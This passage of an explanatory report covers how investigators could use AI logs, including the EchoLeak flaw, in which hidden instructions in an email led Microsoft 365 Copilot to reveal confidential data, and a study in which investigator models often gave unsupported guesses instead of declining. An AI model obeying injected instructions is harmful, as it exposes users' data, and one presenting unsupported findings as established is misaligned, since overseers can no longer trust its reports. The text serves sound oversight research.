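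In serious cases, investigators might also need to run the same model version in the same environment. Ezell and colleagues suggest doing this on the developer's premises or through a special interface that shows some of the model's internal workings. Developers have already allowed some outside testing. For example, the UK and US government AI institutes evaluated OpenAI's o1 before its release.

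EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that researchers found and Microsoft fixed in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the recipient doing anything. Public notices explained the attack but not why Copilot followed the instructions. It might have failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or recognised the difference and complied anyway. These explanations call for different repairs. To determine which explanation is correct, investigators would need the email as Copilot received it, the model's reasoning and its answer. The change logs for Copilot's defences and for the patch would help them judge whether the repair was adequate.

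Even the model's reasoning may not settle the question, because what a model writes doesn't always match how it reached its answer. The proposal also faces practical obstacles. When Ezell and colleagues wrote it, no secure system existed for sharing such records, many regulators lacked the expertise to interpret them, and companies did not know whether keeping them would increase their legal liability. If companies delete records too soon, there may also be nothing to share. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where an agent has access to a user's accounts or helps with financial decisions, even if nobody has reported a problem. They would also limit which customers can have zero-retention contracts.

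### Testing whether logs support a finding

Access to logs is of limited use if the entries can't be connected. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents in a simulated bank. Before each action, an agent had to list short labels for the inputs it relied on. In one run, the agent read a bill, sent money to the account number on it, and gave its basis as "in-3", which a separate table recorded as the label for the bill.

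The researchers asked two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to act as investigators. One question was which earlier record containing the account number the agent had cited. If H is the set of earlier records that contain the number, B the set of labels the agent listed and m the table that translates labels into records, the answer is

H ∩ {m(b) : b ∈ B},

the records that appear in both sets. A reader without the table may guess that in-3 means the bill, but the evidence doesn't establish it. In 28 of the 64 cases, the question could not be answered without the table, and the right response was to decline.

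| Reader | Table supplied | Rightly declined | Supported answers | Unsupported answers | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No | 7 | 0 | 21 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Yes | 0 | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No | 2 | 0 | 26 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 |

Without the table, Sonnet guessed in 26 of the 28 cases and was right in 22. It would have scored well on a test that checked only whether its answers were true, although nothing in the evidence supported them. In 11 cases the two models made the same correct but unsupported guess, so their agreement didn't show that an answer had support. With the table, most answers had support, but across all 64 cases each model still got 15 wrong. A simple program that matched text and looked up labels made no mistakes with or without the table.

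The experiment was small, with 64 cases from 13 tasks in one simulated bank and one answer from each model per condition. No human investigators took part. Yun and colleagues removed the table deliberately, so the results don't show how often real logs lack one. Even a complete table shows only what the agent cited, which may differ from what influenced it.

A configuration identifier can't be interpreted without the release register, just as in-3 can't be interpreted without its table. An investigator could guess the version from the release dates, and might well be right, but a court could not check the guess. The operator should therefore hand over the matching register entries with the rows. If those entries no longer exist, the investigator should report the version as unresolved.
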